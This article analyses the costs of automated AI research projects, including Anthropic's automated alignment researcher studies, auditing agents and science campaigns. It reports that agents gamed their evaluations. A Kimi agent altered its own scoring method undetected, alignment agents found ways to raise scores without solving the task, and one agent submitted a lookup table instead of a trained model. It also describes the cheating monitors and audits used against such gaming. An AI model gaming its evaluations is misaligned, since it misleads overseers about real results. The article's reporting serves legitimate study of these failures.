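Lange and colleagues report API costs in their main text only as a graph and a percentage. On a task that involved improving a training method for language models, they found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cut API costs by 75% compared with Claude Opus 4.7 and reached similar scores faster. But in two of the three Kimi runs, the agent changed how the system measured its score, for example by taking a majority vote over several answers instead of one. Neither the scoring program nor the automated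 checks detected the changes, which the team found by reading through the programs afterwards. Kimi still did well when they excluded the affected programs, so the saving seems real, but the team could confirm this only after checking the programs by hand.

The 936-agent society was a much larger project, but even less information is available about its cost. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server and chat rooms and wrote 936 studies. Maier reports one cost, $52.65 in API charges for 1,408 reviews at a journal that one laboratory founded in the final week. That is less than four cents per review, compared with $0.25 to $0.50 for the first AI Scientist's reviews in 2024.

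The four-cent reviews often failed to distinguish flawed drafts from corrected ones. The journal's referees, who read only the text of a submission, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor tested 276 criticisms by turning them into scripts and running them on the submitted data, and 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion. Maier gives no cost for those tests or for the studies, most of which trained or examined language models of up to 14 billion parameters.

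When developers publish token counts but not dollar figures, readers can estimate the cost only within a wide range. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, the median re-analysis used 126 million tokens, including 1.29 million of output, and took 22 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 produced most of the output. If it had handled everything at list price, the output would have cost about $26. The remaining tokens would have cost about $25 if the model had read them all from the cache, but each 10 million it wrote to the cache instead would have added $48. The total could therefore have been anywhere from about $50 to well over $100.

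Averages can also hide wide variation between runs. On one of the ten tasks in *AIM*, mean input per run ranged from 19 million to 370 million tokens depending on the method, while mean output never exceeded about a million. One method averaged 282 million input tokens over three runs with a standard deviation of 195 million, so its average would be little help in budgeting for a single run.

### Large teams of agents

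Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field or topic, access to its literature, and an instruction to make correct, original progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in optimization theory and physical science, and eight proposals for laboratory experiments in catalysis.

The two researchers paid $800 a month for four subscriptions. They estimate from the session logs that the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at metered rates. The cost per paper varies almost fortyfold depending on which total is used and what counts as a paper.

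| Divided by | One month's fees, $800 | Metered estimate, $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 potential papers | $18 | $333 |
| 22 complete drafts | $36 | $682 |

The $18 is close to the famous $15, but mostly by coincidence. It depends on a flat-rate plan, on a provider that repeatedly reset its usage limits during those weeks, and on counting 23 papers that lack a complete draft of their own. Some of these exist only as notes, and others share one long summary document. The missing drafts matter because Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate, without having measured it, that turning results into a paper took more tokens than finding the results. This was partly because they had five fresh agents review each stage of the writing until no major problems remained. They found no major scientific error in the work they checked, but they had checked only some of it, so nobody can yet calculate a cost per correct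 and original paper.

The largest figures come from a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. About ten thousand agents proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the agents worked for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion output tokens, and checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

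OpenAI did not say what this cost. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars. The model was internal and had no list price, but its output tokens alone would cost $6.5 million at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra. The same estimate puts OpenAI's own computing cost at about $1 million. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how much the price to a customer can exceed the computing cost when the company doing the research also owns the model.

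A proof does not have to cost millions, though. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. An employee without mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says where certain zeros of the function lie. The model proved that more than 66% of those zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, up from about 42%. It produced over 600 initial ideas, directed about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. At the output price of Claude Opus 5.5, that much text would cost about $620. The real bill would be higher because it would include everything the agents read and perhaps reasoning not counted in the 31 million tokens. Even so, the Navier–Stokes run generated about four thousand times as many tokens.

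### Why the range is so wide

The Navier–Stokes proof cost far more than an ordinary project mainly because it used many more agents. If all ten thousand of OpenAI's agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 agent-hours, each using about $7 of output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's price. Athanor's four agents worked 416 agent-hours, and their model calls cost about $2.50 per agent-hour. On that assumption, OpenAI used about two thousand times as many agent-hours as Athanor, at about three times the cost per hour.

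Longer runs cost more for the same reason, and rereading adds to the cost. However, elapsed time is a poor measure of cost. An agent uses no tokens while it waits for a training job, and Zhou and colleagues found that their agents were active for only about 9% of the campaign. Kosmos has a 12-hour limit, but it fits in about 200 rollouts by running up to ten tasks at once in each cycle.

Experiment size affects cost most in projects that train models. A meta-analysis needs no GPUs, while AppliedScientist uses nine GPU-hours per paper, which would cost about $22 at $2.50 an hour. The month-long campaign to build a virtual cell, a model that predicts how cells respond to changes, used 2,020 GPU-hours, which cost $4,040. Its two flat-rate subscriptions cost $200 and $125 a month. Athanor used 3,086 GPU-hours, which accounted for about $10,800 of its $11,800 cost.

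The kind of output also affects when spending stops. AppliedScientist stops after five rounds, and The Agentic Scientist's main campaigns stopped searching after 20, regardless of the paper's quality. Because the amount of work is fixed, their developers can state a cost per paper in advance. A proof has to be complete, so its cost depends on how hard the problem turns out to be, and a failed attempt can cost as much as a successful one. The agents in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment had no stopping point. Their instructions described a publishable result as a milestone, and the bill was still growing when the two researchers published their estimate.

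## What do automated alignment research projects cost?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to detect when they don't. Anthropic has published two studies in which Claude agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), did some of this work. It put the cost of the agents' time at about $22 an hour in April 2026 and about $4 an hour in August, though the two figures cover different things. In both studies, the agents tried to raise a numerical score and received a new score after each attempt, so a finished experiment is easier to define here than a finished paper.

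### The April study

The April study is about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the goal is for the stronger model to outperform the weaker one instead of copying its mistakes. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open-weight models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

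PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The agents shared findings and code, and could send predictions to a scoring server any number of times. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

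The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Nine agents running nonstop for five days would have logged 1,080 hours, so some must have stopped early. Wen and colleagues describe the $18,000 as "compute and API calls", and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as tokens and model training expenses. Neither gives a breakdown. Each training run took less than two hours, but a single method could need many runs. One method that reached 0.93 trained 16 versions of the student and combined their answers.

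Wen and colleagues don't report what the researchers' week cost. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic's team paid human researchers in the August study, two people working eight-hour days for seven days would have cost $16,800, nearly as much as the agents cost. On that estimate, the agents got a far better result for similar money. The researchers had a narrower job, though, because they were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

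The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Because the agents had unlimited submissions, they were in effect choosing methods by their test scores, and some of the winning margin may be luck. But the best method also worked on other data. When the team applied it to math and coding tasks, changing only its settings, it reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic. The coding score was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. A second method reached 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse.

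The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was a different one, which had scored 0.78 in the main experiment. They suspect they adapted it badly, because they tried only the simplest way of reading the model's preferences. So $18,000 bought a very good method for two small models, but nobody yet knows what a method that improves a production model would cost.

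### What the $18,000 leaves out

The $18,000 appears to cover the 800 hours of one nine-agent team and nothing else. The table lists the other work behind the result.

| Other work | Known extent |
|---|---|
| Building the environment | Three datasets, a scoring server, shared storage and baseline code |
| Human baseline | Two researchers, seven days |
| Preliminary runs | "Many development runs", with no count or cost |
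| Second condition | Another nine agents |
| Tests on math and coding | Two methods on two datasets |
| Production test | One method on Claude Sonnet 4 |

The cost of the second condition is the easiest to estimate. Its nine agents had no assigned directions, soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline. If they worked as long as the first team at the same rate, they cost another $18,000. A company that only wanted a good method could have skipped this condition, but Wen and colleagues needed it to learn how much the starting directions mattered.

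The preliminary runs are harder to leave out of the cost, because they shaped the setup that produced the score of 0.97. In those runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and much worse when they had to work from a large pool of ideas written in advance. The team also compared three ways for agents to search one another's findings. If the team had spent the $18,000 on its first design, it would probably have got a lower score.

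Wen and colleagues have released the environment, so anyone can repeat the experiment for close to the marginal cost. A different research problem would need new datasets and a new scoring system. Building them takes care, because agents in this study found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The team had to patch the environment, disqualify results and test methods on fresh data. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than proposing them would have, but they don't say how many hours.

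### The August study

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of reducing ten known failures in open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

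Before the five agents started, four others using the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a survey of the research literature. Each of the five then repeated the same steps many times. It read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that it matched the paper. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia processor, and a separate program scored the result.

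That score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, combined across three to five safety benchmarks. A method scored zero overall unless it improved on every benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

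Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 per hour in API inference, meaning charges for model calls. They don't give a cost per experiment, but their other numbers allow an estimate:

5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960 per failure, at most

$960 / 150 scored methods = $6.40 per method

The 150 is their own rough count of the methods behind each best result. The actual number varied, and in the study's charts Chen and colleagues show from 44 methods for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy. If every team had used its full 48 hours, the cost per method would range from $4.34 to $21.82. The top of that range is doubtful, because a team with so few methods may have stopped early. Across all ten failures, the model calls would have cost at most $9,600, or about $6 for each of the 1,601 methods that the study counts. (The charts add up to 1,660, which makes little difference.)

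A few dollars per experiment is plausible for this kind of work. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes a system that runs research campaigns on optimization problems, reports a similar cost of $3 to $4 per experiment in model calls. Later experiments cost more because the planning agent's history grows throughout a campaign. The August agents avoided this by starting a new session for each method and keeping a short file of what they had already tried.

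The $6.40 pays for one attempt, and most attempts were worse than the one the team reported, so the cost per reported method is the full $960. Much of that went on small improvements, since the agents reached on average about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which would have cost at most $240.

### Costs on top of the $6.40

Training is the most obvious omission. At the $2.50 an hour used earlier for an H100, half an hour of GPU time would add $1.25 per method, and an H200 would probably cost somewhat more. If each agent instead reserved a GPU for the whole 48 hours, the team would use 240 GPU-hours, adding $4 per method. With training included, each method would cost roughly $8 to $10.

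The evaluations also use computing time. Each submitted model answered 700 questions testing general ability, plus safety benchmarks averaging about 200 examples each, and another language model graded the answers for some of these benchmarks. Using fewer benchmarks would save computing time, but it can favor methods that don't work well on other benchmarks. In one test, Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, which measures whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second one, and it made the model worse on a third.

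The $4 rate doesn't appear to cover the literature agents or the code monitors either. Because agents sometimes try to cheat, the team also had a model read the record of every attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. The records are long, so these checks may have cost a noticeable fraction of what the research itself did.

The study also included many runs beyond the ten main ones. In 30 of these extra runs, agents started from an idea written by a human researcher. If each used five agents for the full 48 hours, those 30 runs alone would have cost $28,800 in model calls, three times the maximum for the main experiment.

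### Did the price fall from $22 to $4?

The April rate of $22 an hour includes model training and the August rate of $4 does not, so the difference doesn't mean that automated alignment research became more than five times cheaper in four months. If the April agents had also spent $4 an hour on model calls, training would have accounted for the other $18. The studies also used different versions of Claude, so we can't tell from the rates whether model calls became cheaper or more expensive.

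Two larger experiments in the August study are less prominent but make a better comparison. Chen and colleagues ran them on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each, 12 agents worked for seven days, with eight H100s per agent. The table adds GPU rental at $2.50 an hour to the August figures. It also uses the $4 rate for the larger experiments, which is an assumption.

| Runs | Model calls per agent-hour | GPU rental per agent-hour | Total per agent-hour |
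|---|---|---|---|
| April | Not separated | Not separated | $22 |
| August, small models | $4 | $0.78–2.50 | $4.78–6.50 |
| August, large models | $4 (assumed) | $20 | $24 |

Including processors, an agent-hour in the larger August experiments cost about as much as one in April. The cost of an agent-hour depends mainly on how much hardware is available to the agent. The same was true in the Athanor campaign, where an agent-hour cost about $2.50 for model calls alone and $29 with GPU time included.

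On these assumptions, each of the larger experiments cost about $48,000, of which $40,000 was for processors. The agents produced 340 scored versions of the 32-billion-parameter model and 227 of the 72-billion-parameter model, so each scored version cost about $142 for the smaller model and $213 for the larger one, compared with $8 to $10 in the main study. Nearly half the money for the 72-billion-parameter model was spent after its best version appeared, 80 hours before the end. None of the 112 later versions was better, though nobody could have known that at the time.

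In the experiment closest to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic gives no dollar cost. It calls the best attempt roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure seems to refer to the number of training examples. It therefore doesn't cover the cost of the other attempts, each of which may have required training and testing a very large model.

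### Agents at $4 and researchers at $150

Chen and colleagues compare the $4 with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 people through the company Surge AI. These researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, so each idea cost up to $1,200 and all 30 cost up to $36,000.

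The human ideas covered seven failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. If all five agents worked throughout, that is 32 agent-hours, or $128 in model calls.

The agents had a large advantage, however, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. Each researcher submitted a written proposal, which Chen and colleagues implemented. An agent whose first attempt scored zero could find out which benchmark it had failed and try again, up to dozens of times. This mattered a great deal because failing a single benchmark meant a score of zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, but some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction.

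The deception results suggest how much revision can matter. The best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly, and they differed mainly in their refinements. The human proposal described its training settings as starting values to tune, but its author had no chance to tune them.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. This inflates the human ideas' scores much less, because there were only about four ideas per failure and the team trained each one three times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias, and one of their tests shows why it matters. In simulated conversations designed to provoke deception, the winning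 method did no better than one from the middle of the agents' rankings.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. In its chart for deception, Anthropic shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and human researchers closing 20%. The 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all the proposals from six researchers. In the text, Anthropic reports a much smaller lead, with Claude's best method 20% better than the best human proposal. The comparison with the best human proposal is more useful because a laboratory that paid for six proposals would use the best one.

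The agent's $4 hourly rate excludes hardware, and the researcher's $150 rate excludes the cost of implementing and testing the researchers' ideas and of the second expert who reviewed each proposal. A human who ran the experiments would need processors too. If a person and an agent each had eight H100s, their hourly costs would be about $170 and $24, a sevenfold difference instead of a nearly fortyfold one. An hour of an agent's time is also not the same amount of work as an hour of a researcher's, since the agent spends part of its time waiting for training to finish.

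Chen and colleagues treat the result "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor". They think people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. The $960 pays only for the search. They also note that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest researchers in the field, and that people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

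The study gives one reason to doubt that paying people for ideas would have saved money. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the agents soon converged on the same kind of method. Both groups had access to the same survey of published research, though, so the agents without a human idea still drew on a great deal of human work.

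### Figures from other alignment work

Few other alignment projects report what their agents cost. Those that do mostly give the price of a small, repeatable task, which can be less than a cent.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports one of the lowest costs. Its agents try to explain features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that may correspond to a concept. An agent proposes several explanations, tests each on text that should or should not activate the feature, and revises them. This takes about 17,000 tokens and costs $0.006 per feature, or up to $0.13 with the most capable models. It is about 34 times as expensive as asking a model for a single explanation, but for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model, one of the revised explanations ranked above the original. A model can have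 thousands of features in each layer, and explaining 10,000 of them would cost between $60 and $1,300.

Building an interpretable model costs more than explaining a single feature. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports that 34 runs on algorithmic and language tasks cost $449 with Claude Opus 5.5, $102 with Sonnet 5.5 and $71 with Haiku 5.5, or about $13, $3 and $2 per run at list price, excluding computing time. By the project's estimate, earlier exploratory runs on these tasks cost about $1,240, twice as much as all the final runs together. If Anthropic's studies had a similar ratio, their preliminary work would have cost more than the published runs.

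*Agentic-imodels* (2026), on agents that develop interpretability tools, reports token counts instead of dollar costs. It separates new text from text reread from the cache, and counts the tokens used to test each tool. The testing figure is an estimate based on the number of calls and an assumed length of about 1,050 tokens per call. Still, few projects report the cost of evaluation separately.

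Individual safety audits are also fairly cheap. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent that checks whether a customer has used a provider's training service to make a model harmful. The agent examines the customer's data, questions the model before and after training, and assigns a risk score. Each audit cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average training job it checked. At that price, the study's more than 1,400 audits would have cost about $1,400 in total.

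A provider would have to audit every customer, however, and the agent caught only 56% of harmful jobs when the team set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If one job in a thousand were harmful, the provider would spend about $1,800 on audits for each harmful job it caught, and people would have to investigate about 18 false alarms. The false alarm rate is uncertain because it was estimated from only 100 audits of five harmless models.

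Measuring how well an auditing agent works costs many times more than a single audit, because results vary and the audit has to be repeated. Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. In a test of agents that look for hidden behaviors, Anthropic ran each configuration 16 times per model. At those rates, if one audit costs $1, testing one configuration on one model costs $16 to $20.

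Agents can also check the benchmarks that automated researchers optimize against. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average cost of about $0.60 per task with Claude Opus 4.7 at list price, and attributes the low cost partly to caching. At that rate, checking a benchmark with 200 examples, about the average size in the August study, would cost about $120. Chen and colleagues checked their candidate benchmarks by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each.

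One of the most widely used kinds of audit has no published price. Petri, the open-source tool that produced the simulated conversations in the August study, has one model play a user, a second respond and a third score the exchange. The full default set has more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes its cost only as "a non-trivial API spend". According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the model playing the user typically consumes the most tokens because it processes the whole conversation at every turn. Limiting the number of turns is one of the two main ways to save money.

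Audits could be a substantial cost for an automated research project. In the larger August experiments, every scored version of a model went through 548 audit conversations, for a total of more than 310,000. The audits would have cost about $3,100 at one cent per conversation, or $31,000 at ten cents, which is nearly twice the estimated $16,000 for the research agents' own model calls.

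## How much do the experiments add to the model bill?

No standard markup converts an API cost into a total cost, because the cost of experiments varies widely between projects. Renting GPUs would have roughly doubled the cost of a paper the first AI Scientist wrote with Sonnet, and processors accounted for most of the estimated cost of the larger alignment experiments. In other projects, the experiments add from a few cents to thousands of dollars.

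### Experiments that take seconds

*La Agente Óptima* describes an agent that sets up and supervises searches for better materials and reaction conditions. In one search, the agent looked for metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, that might separate xenon from krypton. Ordinary software assembled each candidate on a computer and measured its pores in about 3.7 seconds, so all 80 evaluations took under five minutes. The model calls cost $11.44.

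The team did not price the five minutes of computing. Even on a processor that rents for $2.50 an hour, that time would have cost about 20 cents, so model calls made up about 98% of the bill.

Model calls averaged 14 cents per candidate, but testing one more would have cost less because $7.84 of the total went to a specialist agent, mostly for writing and checking the program that ran the search. The main agent, which followed the program's progress and interpreted the results, cost the other $3.60, or less than five cents per candidate.

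The experiments were so cheap partly because the search stopped at pore measurements, a first filter that can rule out poor candidates. A real screening study would also simulate how each crystal takes up the two gases, which would add computing time but not necessarily many model calls.

The same system also searched for cobalt catalysts, which required quantum-mechanical calculations that took a median of 17 minutes each. The 14 evaluations used 4.87 GPU-hours, or about $12 at $2.50 an hour, while the model calls cost $53.29. *La Agente Óptima* describes the overhead of an agent like the one in the crystal search as negligible next to 4.87 hours of GPU time, but that overhead and the GPU time cost about the same.

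The 4.87 hours include only the time calculations were running. The session lasted nearly five days, much of it spent waiting for people to reply. Renting a GPU for the whole session would have cost about $300, making it by far the largest expense.

### An even split between models and processors

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild AI tools used in biology from a published abstract or paper. The three tools were ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given protein shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein shapes; and an unnamed closed-source tool that designs drug-like molecules. The agents received training data and had up to 12 hours on one A10, a mid-range Nvidia processor, to train a working replacement.

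The 72 attempts cost an average of $10.32 each for model calls and $10.74 each for GPU time. The team priced tokens at list price and the GPU at Amazon's on-demand rate of $1.624 an hour. They counted the whole time the agent's machine existed, including setup, shutdown and idle GPU time while the agent wrote code. They did not count the cost of a second machine that scored the finished tools.

The table gives the cost of model calls plus GPU time for each model and tool, averaged over six attempts. The last column is calculated from the other three.

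| Model | Molecule design | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 | Share spent on model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $13.04 + $9.61 | $19.14 + $12.10 | $35.16 + $19.12 | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | $3.08 + $7.94 | $6.69 + $11.21 | $20.59 + $17.79 | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.00 + $1.33 | $2.92 + $5.04 | $2.29 + $2.29 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | $4.84 + $10.07 | $6.52 + $13.26 | $8.58 + $19.13 | 32% |

The split between model and experiment costs depends as much on the choice of model as on the experiments. On RFdiffusion3, Opus and Qwen each used nearly all of their 12 hours, at a cost of about $19 each, but Opus's model calls cost four times as much as Qwen's. An API-only figure would leave out about a third of the cost of the Opus attempts and more than two thirds for Qwen.

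GPT-5.6 Sol used only about 1.4 GPU-hours on each of its six attempts at RFdiffusion3 because it submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones.

The even split also depends on the time limit, which kept the GPU cost of an attempt to about $19.50. That budget was enough to match the published scores of the molecule-design tool and ProteinMPNN, but no agent clearly succeeded with RFdiffusion3. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran RFdiffusion3's original training code for 12 hours on the same kind of GPU, none of the protein shapes it generated passed their quality test. Rebuilding RFdiffusion3 properly would probably take far more GPU time, and model calls might then be a small part of the cost.

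### Paying for a GPU while the agent waits

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents more open-ended work. They took five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent a method that beat the older ones. Each run of their main agent, which used GPT-5, had one A100 GPU, could spend up to $10 on model calls, and could last up to 12 hours.

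Twelve hours of GPU time cost $24 at $2.00 an hour, the rate that the virtual-cell campaign used for an A100. A run that reached both limits would cost more than twice as much in GPU time as in model calls. The team ran each task three times, then gave the best run on each task another $10 and 12 hours. If every run had reached its limits, the total would have been $200 for model calls and $480 for GPU time. At $1.50 an hour, the GPU time would have cost $360.

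Many runs spent less than the API limit. Model calls for the main part of each task cost $4.31 on average, ranging from $1.62 for a reinforcement-learning task to $9.66 for one that matched images with text. GPU costs don't fall in the same way when an agent makes fewer calls, because the project still pays for the GPU while the agent waits.

One agent, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, waited about eight hours for a training job that had crashed. It noticed that the log had stopped updating but decided the output was probably delayed. At $2 an hour, eight hours on an A100 cost $16, and the few model calls needed to check the log would probably have cost much less.

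Even when nothing crashed, results generally stopped improving after about nine hours, so the last three hours would have added $6 to the cost of each run for little benefit. The team's choice of an A100 GPU may also have raised the cost, since it has 80 gigabytes of memory and the tasks need at most 12.

### A thousand GPU-hours of simulation

In *MatHarness*, agents studied copper–zinc alloys, which are used as catalysts for making methanol. They examined how molecules formed during the reaction change the position of zinc atoms near the metal's surface. For each arrangement of atoms, they ran a quantum-mechanical simulation that repeatedly adjusted the atoms' positions to lower the energy.

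These simulations took about 970 GPU-hours on a shared pool of H100s and older V100s. The team calculated the total by multiplying the running time of each simulation by the number of processors it used, but did not convert it to dollars. The cost depends directly on the hourly rate:

970 GPU-hours × $2 = $1,940

970 GPU-hours × $4 = $3,880

A single rate is only approximate here because V100s usually rent for less than H100s.

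The 970 hours include tests and restarts but apparently not the time processors were idle between simulations. Reserving the pool of about ten processors for the five days of continuous simulation would have taken 1,200 GPU-hours and cost $2,400 to $4,800. Reserving it for the whole project, about two weeks, would have taken about 3,400 GPU-hours and cost roughly $6,700 to $13,400. On a shared cluster, other people can use the idle processors, so it is reasonable to charge the project only for running time. A team renting its own machines might have to pay for the idle time too.

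The agents could not replace the expensive simulations with a cheaper method. They first estimated the energies of 171 arrangements with a machine-learning model, and the estimates suggested that most of the molecules had little effect on the zinc, but the full simulations showed that most of the molecules drove zinc away from the surface. More accurate results would have cost even more. Only 21 of the 50 main simulations met the strict standard for a finished calculation, and the agents accepted the other 29 once the energy had stopped changing much.

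The model bill is less certain. The upper limit of a few tens of dollars is based on a cost of about $0.006 for the most expensive kind of audit call. The estimate lists only hundreds of audits, some group discussions, literature checks and writing. It does not list the main research agent, which took about 10,000 turns using tools. The team also paid for some of its model use through flat-rate subscriptions.

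The campaigns in *La Agente Óptima* cost roughly 5 to 10 cents per model call. If the research agent's turns cost about the same, they would have added $500 to $1,000. This is only a rough check because the two projects used different models, but it suggests that the figure of a few tens of dollars could be far too low.

The simulations would still have cost more than the model calls. With a model bill of $30, model calls would make up about 1% of the combined cost. With a bill of $1,000, they would make up 20% to 34%, depending on the GPU rate.

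### Reagents, solvent and laboratory equipment

Few projects with physical experiments publish a breakdown of their laboratory costs. *La Agente Óptima* gives one for a five-day campaign in which its agent controlled a chemistry robot. The robot pumped small samples through a reactor under bright light to attach a group of fluorine atoms to a molecule, then measured how much product had formed. The agent chose the ingredients, light level and reaction time for 23 experiments.

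| Item | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent | €71.93 | Running reactions, moving samples and cleaning tubes |
| Reagents | €26.07 | Ingredients at research-scale list prices |
| Electricity | €3.79 | The lamp, pumps, instruments and computer |
| Model calls | €100.79 | $109.55, converted at €0.92 to the dollar |
| Total | €202.58 | |

Model calls therefore cost about as much as everything else combined. Laboratory costs were low because each reaction used only 0.65 milliliters of liquid. Moving each sample and cleaning the tubes took another 25 milliliters of solvent, which accounted for about €69 of the €98 spent on solvent and reagents.

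The total excludes the operators' time, which the team did not measure, and purification of the product, which the team did not do. It also excludes the cost of buying and maintaining the equipment. The campaign occupied the robot for 34 hours, so an equipment charge of €6 an hour would double the total. A laboratory that already owns an idle robot might reasonably ignore this cost, but one that rents equipment or has other users waiting could not.

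The team compared this campaign with an earlier one in which a person directed the same robot. The earlier campaign cost €232.51 for 50 experiments and achieved a higher best yield, 70.9% compared with 58.8%. The agent's campaign cost 13% less, including model calls, because it used fewer than half as many experiments.

However, the team left seven of the agent's runs out of the 23. Three gave no usable measurement, the team discarded three when it restarted part of the campaign, and one never returned a result. At the average of €4.26 per experiment for solvent and reagents, those seven runs would have cost about €30. Adding them brings the agent's total to about €232, the same as the human-directed campaign, unless that campaign also had uncounted runs.

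### When is the API bill a small part of the total?

Model calls are likely to be a small part of the cost when each experiment trains a model or runs a simulation for hours, especially on several processors at once. Their share also falls when the project pays for hardware while the agent waits, or when the agent uses a cheap model. It can fall further if a program runs many experiments without calling the agent each time. In a physical laboratory, expensive materials and instrument charges also lower the share.

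A reader can estimate the share with a simple calculation:

model calls' share = model bill / (model bill + GPU-hours × hourly rate + materials and instrument charges)

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $10 pays for four GPU-hours. If a project without laboratory costs uses more than four GPU-hours for every $10 of model calls, the calls make up less than half of the combined cost. If it uses more than 36, they make up less than a tenth.

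The table shows this calculation for the computing projects above and for Athanor, the language-model training campaign. The copper–zinc project has ranges because its model bill and GPU rate are uncertain.

| Project | Processor-hours per $10 of model calls | Hourly rate | Model calls' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous-crystal search | 0.07 | $2.50 | 98% |
| Cobalt-catalyst search | 0.9 | $2.50 | 81% |
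| Rebuilding biological AI tools | 6.4 | $1.624 | 49% |
| Machine-learning tasks, at their limits | 12 | $2.00 | 29% |
| Athanor | About 30 | $3.50 | 8% |
| Copper–zinc simulations | 10–320 | $2–4 | 1–34% |

GPU time counts as an experiment cost only if it was used to run experiments. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of AI scientists on simulated medical data, five of the nine models ran on the team's own processors. The team priced that GPU time at $2.50 an hour, for a total of $44.02 over 300 attempts. That total is part of the model bill because the GPUs were running the language models.

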